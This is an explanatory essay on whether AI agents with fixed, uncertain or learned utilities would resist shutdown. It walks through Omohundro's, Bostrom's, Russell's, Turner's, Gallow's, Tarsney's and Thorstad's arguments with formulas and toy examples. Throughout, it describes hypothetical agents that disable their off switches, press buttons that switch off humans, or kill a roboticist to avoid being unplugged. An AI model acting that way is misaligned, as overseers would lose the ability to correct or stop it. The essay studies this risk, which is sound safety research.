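# Self-preservation in agents whose utilities are uncertain and learned

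## How a fixed goal leads to self-preservation

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program. Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps an agent running, such as guarding its off switch or copying itself to another machine. Since 2008, some researchers have argued that a capable artificial agent will tend to preserve itself under almost any goal, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If they are right, cutting the power, the simplest remedy for a misbehaving machine, may not work.

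The usual argument is about an agent that has one goal, fixed in advance, and no doubts about it. But people are often unsure what they value, and some researchers want to build machines that start out unsure what to pursue and learn it by watching human behaviour. It is harder to say whether such agents would also protect their own operation, because that depends on which steps of the original argument still hold for them.

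### The chess robot and the coffee robot

Later authors treat the papers of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as the starting point for this argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described a drive toward self-protection that leads systems to try to prevent harm to themselves. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off or destroyed, so any action that lets this happen has very low utility by its own standard, and it will work to prevent it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, adds that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since a utility function about chess puts no negative weight on murder. Omohundro (2016),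 in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to his friends.

Chess is this robot's terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Staying on is an instrumental subgoal, which it pursues only because doing so helps with the chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this example into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different terminal goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) includes survival among these subgoals if the agent's goal extends some way into the future and the agent could make success more likely by still being around then. The agent need not place any terminal value on its own survival. Bostrom made an exception for software agents that can duplicate themselves, which may have little reason to protect one particular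 copy and more reason to protect the goal that all the copies share.

In the 2016 *Scientific American* article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Russell later put this argument on a lecture slide as a syllogism, which concludes that the robot must disable the switch.

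### What the argument assumes

The syllogism depends on several unstated assumptions, and explaining them requires some terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To rank gambles, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the expected utility. A gamble with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4 but would give it up for a certain 6.

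Omohundro expects a machine to choose in this way because of a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. As Russell (2022) summarises it in *If We Succeed*, any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as though it maximised the expected value of a utility function. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. In Omohundro's example of an agent that breaks this condition, the agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro expects a system that can modify itself to find and remove such faults. This is a reason to expect the system to have some utility function, but it doesn't establish which outcomes get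 high utility. An agent that ranked being off above everything else could still have transitive preferences, so the low score of shutdown has to come from the content of the goal.

With that in place, the classical argument has four premises.

1. The agent has a fixed utility function, which it takes for granted.
2. It chooses the available action with the highest expected utility.
3. By its utility function, a future in which it is off scores below one in which it goes on acting.
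4. It has, and knows that it has, some means of making shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the benefit.

It follows that the agent uses the means. The arithmetic is short. Let V(on) be the expected utility of continuing to operate and V(off) the utility of being off. Let p be the probability of shutdown if the agent leaves the switch alone, q the lower probability if it interferes, and c the cost of interfering, in units of utility. Leaving the switch alone is worth

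(1 − p) · V(on) + p · V(off),

while interfering is worth

(1 − q) · V(on) + q · V(off) − c.

Subtract the one from the other, and interfering comes out ahead exactly when

(p − q) · (V(on) − V(off)) > c.

The incentive is the reduction in risk multiplied by what the agent stands to lose. The formula has no term for fear of death or for any liking for existence itself.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step, plays the role of the utility function. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the agent is in one of a set of states at each time step and takes one of a set of actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward n steps away is multiplied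 by γⁿ. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

Russell used this setting in a 2019 online exchange, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy process, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell concluded that the agent will necessarily press the button, as a matter of simple mathematics. If the risk of being switched off is 1 per cent and the coffee is worth 1, ignoring the button gives the agent an expected reward of 0.99, while pressing it gives 1.

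"Necessarily" is slightly too strong, because it assumes that pressing the button has no downside. Suppose that pressing it delays the coffee by one step and that γ is 0.95. Pressing now yields 0.95 of the coffee's undelayed value, while accepting a 1 per cent risk of shutdown yields 0.99. The agent still has the same reason to prevent shutdown, but it now presses the button only when the risk exceeds 5 per cent.

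### The objection that nobody built in a survival instinct

Russell's opponents in that exchange were Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They had just published *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. Its central point is that animals have a survival instinct because evolution gave them one, while AI never had to evolve and so has no such instinct unless somebody puts it there. Boudry (2026) repeated the objection in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. According to the summary printed with the essay in HumanProgress, where it is titled *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the instrumental convergence thesis relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms. On this view, properly designed AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control.

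Defenders of the classical argument answer that an agent needs no survival instinct because it derives self-preservation as a subgoal. In Omohundro's example from Self-Aware Systems, the programmer builds no self-protection into the chess robot, but the robot still keeps itself from being unplugged. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) accepts the critics' premise that a robot may be completely indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, but argues that it must still avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says of self-preservation that an agent able to create subgoals "will derive this goal" even if nobody supplies it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues from an engineer's perspective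 that staying active helps a system finish its task, whether or not it has feelings.

The word "drive", which Omohundro chose and Bostrom disliked, causes part of the trouble because it suggests an urge. Bostrom draws a comparison with tax returns, which most people file for good instrumental reasons, though no one would say they have a drive to do so.

This reply is a sound answer to the argument from evolution. LeCun's other points are stronger, however, because they bear on the quantities in the formula. LeCun observed that the robot no longer has an interest in staying on once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct for a goal with an end, because after delivery V(on) equals V(off) and the left-hand side is zero. LeCun also said that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to leave out safeguard terms, and a penalty for tampering with the switch does raise c. The risk that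 people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them, which Zador pointed out, also raises c.

Russell replied in the debate that the toy process proves, as it was meant to, that dangerous behaviour requires no emotions, and that people put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. His example was Facebook, where LeCun worked, which had once maximised clicks and later had to stop. Their remaining dispute is about engineering, over whether designers can be relied on to write the right penalties before the machine is too capable to correct.

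In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reconstructs the argument in three steps: for a wide range of goals, survival raises the chance of success; so agents with those goals are likely to pursue survival; so they are likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that the second step does not follow from the first if an agent has several terminal goals. Survival may help with one goal while another, such as respect for what people prefer, counts against resisting shutdown. Predicting resistance therefore requires knowing the agent's goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that arguments about existential risk require still more, because they concern cases where the agent's own actions would cause a catastrophe, which would thwart a great many goals.

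Thorstad's point is best read as requiring that V(on) and V(off) in the third premise be totals over everything the agent values. It is not enough that staying on would serve some of those values. The chess robot meets this requirement easily because it values only chess. How many possible goals meet it is a separate question.

### A numerical example

Suppose an agent can be off, which has value 0, or stay on and do either A or B. There are three hypotheses about what A and B are worth.

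| Hypothesis | Probability | Off | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.4 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| H2 | 0.4 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| H3 | 0.2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The classical argument concerns an agent that is certain of its utilities. An agent certain of H1 does A and gets 10 if it stays on, and gets 0 if it is off. If somebody is sure to press the switch, and the agent can disable it completely, the agent will give up any amount of utility below 10 to do so. If the chance of a press is one half, it will give up any amount below 5.

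An agent certain of H2 behaves in the same way, except that it does B. An agent certain of H3 prefers to be off, because anything it does while on lowers its utility by 10, so it will leave the switch alone or press it. All three agents have fixed goals and maximise expected utility. The third lacks the incentive to survive only because shutdown does not have lower utility than continued action.

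The agent acts on what it is certain of, whether or not it is true. Suppose H3 is true but the agent is certain of H1. It will resist being switched off, do A expecting 10, and bring about −10. A person who foresaw this would be right to try to switch it off, but the agent would treat the attempt, like a lightning strike, as one more hazard that could keep it from getting 10.

### Two meanings of "uncertain" and two of "learned"

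The probabilities in the table can describe two different situations. In one, the agent is uncertain which utility function it should maximise, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are its degrees of belief. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, for example, aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good a given action would be by that person's standards.

In the other situation, the agent has a definite goal and acts on it without hesitation, but its makers do not know which goal it has. The probabilities then describe the makers' uncertainty, not the agent's. Bostrom's thesis applies here, since he offered it as a way of predicting what an agent will do when one knows next to nothing about its terminal goals. The makers' uncertainty gives the agent no reason to hesitate, so an agent certain of H1 will guard its off switch just as firmly however little its makers know about its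 goal.

"Learned" is ambiguous in a similar way. An agent can learn by updating probabilities. Its prior is the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before seeing some piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probabilities it gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent in the example saw something that ruled out H3 and was equally likely under H1 and H2, its posterior would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This kind of learning is called value learning when the hypotheses are utility functions, and the evidence is then often what people do or say. Russell describes a machine that starts with a prior over a person's reward function and revises it as they interact.

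Training a neural network is learning in another sense. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores well. The resulting goal is "learned", but the network need not assign probabilities to different goals, and its goal may be as fixed as the chess robot's. Thorstad discusses a model of this kind by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which training leaves an agent with one of many reward functions that all do equally well on the situations it has met. The agent acts on the one it got, and only an observer is uncertain which one that is. A claim that learned goals make an agent safer, or more dangerous, can therefore be true in one sense of "learned" and false in the other.

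The agent's uncertainty about its utilities, combined with learning, affects the four premises to different degrees. Instead of taking a single utility function for granted, the agent considers several, each with a probability. It can still maximise expected utility by averaging over these hypotheses, and has difficulty only if its preferences leave some outcomes unranked. The premise that shutdown scores below continued action is the most vulnerable. The expected value of acting may fall below zero, or staying on may become more attractive because it lets the agent learn what is worth doing. A person's attempt to switch the agent off may also be evidence about which hypothesis is true. An agent that learns its utilities from people may have more ways to avoid shutdown, because it can interfere with the people and data it learns from as well as with the switch.

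## How many possible goals favour survival

Suppose an agent has a definite goal but its makers do not know which one. They cannot work out whether V(on) exceeds V(off) for this agent, but they can ask for what share of its possible goals it would. Bostrom's answer was "a wide range", which does not say how to count them. Later authors have tried to count, and their results seem to conflict. In one model a clear majority of goals favour staying on, in another half do, and in a third nearly all do.

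### Counting relabellings

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions. They kept the environment fixed and moved the rewards among its states.

In the running example, the agent can move from its starting state to Off, where it stays for ever, or to a waiting room. From the waiting room it can go to A or B, where it also stays for ever. The numbers in the earlier table can be read as the rewards the agent collects for each step it spends in a state. If it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the few steps on the way make no difference, so the best policy is to head for whichever of Off, A and B has the highest reward.

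Under H1 the three rewards are 0, +10 and −10. There are six ways of distributing these numbers over the three states.

| Off | A | B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −10 | Stay on, do A (this is H1) |
| 0 | −10 | +10 | Stay on, do B (this is H2) |
| −10 | +10 | 0 | Stay on, do A |
| −10 | 0 | +10 | Stay on, do B |
| +10 | 0 | −10 | Shut down |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | Shut down |

Four of the six versions favour staying on. H3, which gives 0 to Off and −10 to both A and B, has only three versions because two of its numbers are equal. H3 itself favours being off, but the other two versions give the 0 to A or to B, so they favour staying on.

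The general proof starts with any reward function that makes Off the best state and exchanges the rewards of Off and A. A is now the best state, so the agent should stay on. Repeating the exchange restores the original, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. At least as many relabellings therefore favour staying on as favour shutdown. Exchanging the rewards of Off and B gives a second set that favours staying on, which is why the ratio here is two to one. If the agent could settle in any of n states while on, and all the rewards were different, only one relabelling in n + 1 would favour shutdown.

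Turner and colleagues call the set of all relabellings of a reward function its orbit. They say that one action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. They prove that, in this sense, agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay for ever, as long as they could settle somewhere else. Shutdown is usually such a state in these models, and because the agent can't leave it, not ending up there means never entering it. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost goes to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. The tendency comes from the structure of the environment, so it can arise even if nobody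 built in a survival instinct.

### What the count leaves out

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always observe which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to less idealized cases but do not prove it.

The shutdown result also depends on the discount factor γ, because it is for average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so it compares Off with the waiting room. If the relabellings shuffle the waiting room's reward along with the others, half of them favour Off and half favour the waiting room. A companion theorem holds at every γ, but it requires a strict symmetry in which the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including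 the timing of each visit.

The last condition is that every relabelling counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also warn against reading the theorem as a tautology about power, because an action can lead to a state with more power, by their formal measure, and still be the wrong choice for most reward functions.

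The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the equal count with an example called Dreamland. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent can never leave the network and can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the running example, three such states would be enough, since Dreamland would then hold three of the five places where the agent could settle, and three fifths of the relabellings would favour it.

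Thorstad sees two possible replies. A defender of the theorem can accept the conclusion, but then the danger is easy to remedy by building a Dreamland and telling the agent about it. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, and as little different from being off. The second reply is more plausible, because goals are likely to concern the differences between A and B, whereas the imaginary sheep in Dreamland are all much alike. But this reply relies on a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and counting goals was meant to avoid such claims.

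Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on relabellings of them. An agent certain of H3 leaves its switch alone, regardless of the other two members of its orbit. The count can predict something only if there is reason to think the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other members. On the most natural reading, this means that slightly different training would have produced a different relabelling, which is a claim about training that no theorem about the state graph can establish.

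### Random desires and even odds

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws an agent's desires at random and reaches a more modest conclusion. Gallow, also a philosopher, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires an observer knows nothing. Each possible world W, meaning each complete way things might turn out, has a number for how well it satisfies those desires. The observer's probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions:

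- Every world has the same expected number, μ.
- The probabilities are symmetric, so a world is as likely to be x above μ as x below it.
- Learning the numbers of some worlds gives no information about the others.

Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility. The three conditions imply that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If one act is guarding the off switch and the other is leaving it alone, with no choices afterwards, the chance that Sia prefers to guard it is one half. This is why Gallow says that an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of making a choice that promotes its survival.

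With three or more acts, Sia becomes more likely to choose some than others. To show this, Gallow also assumes that the utilities of worlds all follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then σ times the square root of the sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds, where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does act A. This is σ for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71σ for an act with two equally likely outcomes. The expected utility of the certain act varies more, so it is more often the highest and more often the lowest. In Gallow's three-act example, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

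So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, but it isn't clear that this helps survival. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, the future may be harder to predict with Sia in it. If each act leads to its own distinct worlds, so that Sia may care about the act as well as its results, then each of n acts also has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

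Two other biases appear when Sia makes several choices in a row. One is towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and the other is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow's draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* describes a game in which Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Sia takes the first prize only if it is better than every later one. With ten prizes and no reason to expect any to be better than another, that happens one time in ten.

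A preference for more choices is not the same as a preference for survival, as Gallow shows with a version of Russian roulette. In each round Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more possible choices, so if Sia's desires are chosen at random, it is more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

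### Why the two models disagree

A reader who commented on Gallow's draft identified the main source of the disagreement. The even-odds result compares two complete plans, while the thesis of instrumental convergence is about first steps. A first step such as staying switched on or improving one's technology may begin a great many plans, so it can be the right start for most goals even if, between any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one.

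The running example shows that both results can be true of the same agent. If the values of Off, A and B are drawn independently from one distribution, "be off" beats "stay on and do A" half the time, as Gallow proves. But an agent that stays on can do whichever of A and B is better, so it prefers Off only if Off beats both, which happens one time in three. The agent therefore stays on with probability two thirds, which matches the count of relabellings.

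The extra sixth comes entirely from the agent's freedom to choose later. If a coin toss decided between A and B, staying on would be worth the average of the two, and the probability would fall back to one half. The same would be true for an agent that expected to keep running but have no influence on what happened.

The reader proposed a world that runs for a million time steps, in which an agent can improve its technology early and make larger changes later. Gallow accepted that more plans begin with the steps that open up later choices, but added that these plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger in the reader's world. The reader answered that if this world were fully predictable and the number of available actions stayed constant, neither bias would apply, and early improvement would still be worth having under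 most goals. That seems right for such a world, but real decisions about off switches may not resemble it.

### Survival as a larger set of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power to include the freedom to choose later. Tarsney describes the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy in the tree produces a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. In the simplest sense, one position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent choose from every lottery available in the other, plus at least one more.

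Tarsney also treats the agent's utilities as random, but makes weaker assumptions than Gallow. The assumptions are that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, that every range of utility functions has a nonzero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. When one of two positions ranks higher in power, a random agent may be at least as likely to choose that position as the other (weak convergence), more likely to choose it (strict) or practically certain to choose it (absolute).

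An agent that is off has only one lottery over outcomes, the one the world produces without it. If it were on, it could get that lottery by doing nothing, or choose others. No utility function makes the smaller set of lotteries better, and some make the larger set better, so survival is at least strictly convergent. Tarsney argues that it is usually absolutely convergent as well. If a running agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, it can improve slightly on the world without it, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others.

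This result is much stronger than two thirds, and it assumes that an agent that is on can reproduce the effect of being off. If we add a third act to the running example, idling, which is worth 0 under every hypothesis, the same as Off, agents certain of H1 or H2 still gain 10 by staying on. An agent certain of H3, which used to prefer being off, is now indifferent, so being off is no longer better under any hypothesis.

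The assumption fails if the agent's goal concerns its own operation, such as saving the electricity it uses or having people carry on without it. It also fails if people behave differently when the agent is on. Tarsney admits that the assumption is somewhat idealised. It fails for H3 as it stands in the original table, because nothing the agent can do while on is as good as being off.

Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to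 please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. We can't predict which position a random agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects the convergence thesis to be useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of such power. It would be much less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

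### Favoured, likely and dominant

These results support three different claims about survival. Survival is *favoured* if an agent is more likely to choose it than some alternative, or more likely to choose it than if it picked an option at random. It is *likely* if the agent will probably choose it, given the goals that agents of its kind actually have. It is *dominant* if it is at least as good as the alternative under every goal.

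Gallow shows that an option can be favoured over another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both choices are very unlikely. Turner and colleagues' theorem shows that survival is favoured across relabellings, and it would show that survival is likely only if the relabellings were equally probable. The observer in the running example gave the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so for that observer the chance that the agent wants to stay on is 0.8, whereas equal probabilities would make it two thirds. Tarsney's argument shows that survival is dominant if idling is as good as being off and the agent loses nothing by staying on.

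None of the three words describes the size of the incentive. In the formula from the previous section, the agent interferes with its switch if (p − q) · (V(on) − V(off)) exceeds the cost c. Counting goals shows only how often V(on) − V(off) is positive. Averaging reward over an unlimited future also removes the effect of c, because a single loss averaged over infinitely many steps is zero.

If disabling the off switch reduces an agent's utility, fewer goals may favour resisting shutdown. Suppose the numbers in the six relabellings of H1 are total utilities, someone is sure to press the switch, and disabling it loses the agent 12. In the two cases where Off is worth −10 and the best act is worth +10, the agent gains 20 by staying on, so it disables the switch. In the two cases where Off is worth 0, it would gain only 10, so it allows the shutdown. Four of the six goals favour survival, but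 only two favour resisting shutdown when doing so loses 12. Tarsney thinks the most interesting open calculation is how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would lose it a lot of utility. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about catastrophic risk.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Thorstad objects that an agent's other goals may count against survival, much as people who want money refrain from robbing banks because they respect the law. The formal models partly answer this objection, because a utility function over complete outcomes combines everything the agent cares about. A random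 utility function is therefore in effect a random set of goals with random weights.

But the same difficulty arises in choosing probabilities. If utilities are random, an agent is no more likely to value complying with a shutdown request than defying it. Tarsney accepts this symmetry as a consequence of knowing nothing about the agent, but developers do know something about an actual system because they trained it.

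### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training when counting goals. In their model, the agent learns one of the many reward functions that make its behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. They call the set of all such reward functions the training-compatible goal set.

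One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. That training was compatible with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. In a test with the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and others lead to further states, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Changing the rewards of those reachable states doesn't affect how well a reward function fits the training data, so the exchange argument applies again. Krakovna and Kramar exchange the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, one that the agent can keep returning to. They count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues the agent goes on collecting the reward of the state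 it ends in. The agent collects the recurrent state's reward on every visit, and V is the discounted number of visits.

In the running example, the agent reaches A on its second step and stays there, so V = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, V is 9. Suppose that Off has a reward of 10, A has a reward of 1, and the other states have 0. Apart from a common factor, shutting down is worth 10 and going to A is worth 9, so the agent shuts down. Exchanging the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and going to A worth 90. In general, if V is greater than 1, shutdown can't be best both before and after the exchange. For this graph, that requires γ above 0.5.

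Each recurrent state that meets the condition gives a different exchange. If there are n such states, for every reward function that favours shutdown there are at least n others that are equally compatible with the training and favour avoiding it. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is two thirds for two such states and 99 per cent for 99.

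To turn this share into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. Their other stated simplifying assumptions are finitely many states, a high discount factor and a complete break between the new states and the old ones. They also assume that no reward is negative, which excludes agents that would shut down to escape further losses.

Thorstad uses an example to reject the assumption that all reward functions that fit an agent's past experience are equally probable. If you came across somebody's unattended pet albino snake for the first time, you could walk away or steal it, and you would presumably walk away. Adding more options, such as using the snake to frighten children, would hardly make that less likely. Under the assumption, however, your experience with other people's property would not affect what you do, because it never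 included this snake. The chance that you walk away would be at most one half and would fall with every further option.

Trained systems learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and these features carry over to situations they have not met, so they do not treat new states as blank. Thorstad concludes that a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour requests may well honour a shutdown request in an unfamiliar setting, particularly if the request is urgent and there are good reasons for it.

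This is a convincing objection to the figure of n/(n + 1), but it does not show that the true probability is low, because features can also carry over in the wrong way. The CoinRun agent systematically generalised to the end of the level, rather than picking at random from everything compatible with its training. Thorstad answers that such examples come from very simple systems, and that the language model GPT-4o, when asked, rejected a similar mistake in another game and explained what was wrong with it. The model's answer in conversation is weaker evidence than its behaviour in the game would be. Thorstad also allows that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and favours adding more. If goals spread from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones through shared features, the examples of shutdown that a system meets in training matter far more than the number of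 states it could reach by staying on.

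## Uncertainty about utilities that nothing can settle

In the counting arguments, the agent knows its own goal and only an observer is unsure of it. Now suppose the agent itself does not know which utility function it should maximise. In the simplest case, its uncertainty is permanent because nothing it could observe would change its probabilities. Someone who has read every argument about whether insects matter morally, and still thinks each side is equally likely to be right, is close to this position.

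### Averaging over the hypotheses

Suppose the agent gives probability pᵢ to the hypothesis that Uᵢ is the right utility function, and action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a). An expected-utility maximiser averages over both the outcomes and the hypotheses, so the action is worth

Σᵢ pᵢ · Σₒ P(o | a) · Uᵢ(o).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so this equals

Σₒ P(o | a) · Ū(o), where Ū(o) = Σᵢ pᵢ · Uᵢ(o).

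The second expression is the expected utility for an agent that is certain of Ū, the average utility function. Since the probabilities pᵢ never change, Ū never changes either. The uncertain agent therefore makes the same choices as an agent with the fixed goal Ū.

The running example shows how this affects the incentive to survive. The last column gives the most utility the agent would give up to disable the switch if someone were sure to press it.

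| Probabilities of H1, H2, H3 | Off | A | B | Most it would sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +10 | −10 | 10 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | +4 | −6 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Nothing |

With the original probabilities, A is worth 0.4 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 − 0.2 · 10 = −2, and so is B. The agent prefers to be off, even though it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two acts is worth +10, because it doesn't know which one, and either act has a 60 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it expected to find out which, staying on would be worth more. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A is worth +4, so the agent prefers to stay on. In general, A is worth 20 times the probability of H1, minus 10, and the same holds for B and H2, so this agent prefers to stay on whenever it gives H1 or H2 a probability above one half.

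Uncertainty can also leave the incentive unchanged. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the truth is H1 or a variant of H1 in which B is worth 0 instead of −10. A is worth +10 either way, so the agent defends its switch as strongly as if it were certain. Uncertainty alone can therefore reduce the drive to survive, remove it or leave it as it was, depending on whether the hypotheses disagree about the agent's best action while it is on.

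The calculation also requires the utilities under different hypotheses to be on a common scale. An agent certain of H3 would make the same choices if A and B were worth −100 instead of −10, because being off would still be better. But an agent with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would now prefer to be off, because the change lowers the expected value of A from +4 to −5. Expected utility theory doesn't determine which scale is right, so a designer who relies on an agent's doubts to keep it modest is also relying on a choice of scale.

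### Values that no single ranking can satisfy

Some doubts may be permanent because the values themselves conflict. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations, that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. One such principle excludes the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Together, the principles imply a cycle in which X is better than Y, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, like the one among the cities in Omohundro's example. Learning values from people's comparisons doesn't remove the cycle, because those people hold the conflicting principles too.

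Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense, and describes two replacements. A partial order leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. An uncertain ordering gives a probability that one outcome is better than another, such as 70 per cent that X is better than Y. Some risk of violating a principle always remains. If n principles form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so their probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. In a cycle of four, at least one principle has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated.

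An uncertain ordering gives the probability that one outcome is better than another, but not how much better. An agent with only this information can't average utilities, so it needs a different decision rule, and Eckersley mentions two. The agent could draw at random from the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best. Or it could take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

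These rules can reverse the result of averaging, so dropping the average does not in itself make an agent more willing to be off. With the original probabilities, A and B each have a 0.4 chance of being the best option, while Off has only 0.2. If "sufficiently likely" means at least 0.3, an agent following the first rule always stays on and does A or B, although averaging favours Off. An agent following the second rule finds A and B tied, so it asks for supervision.

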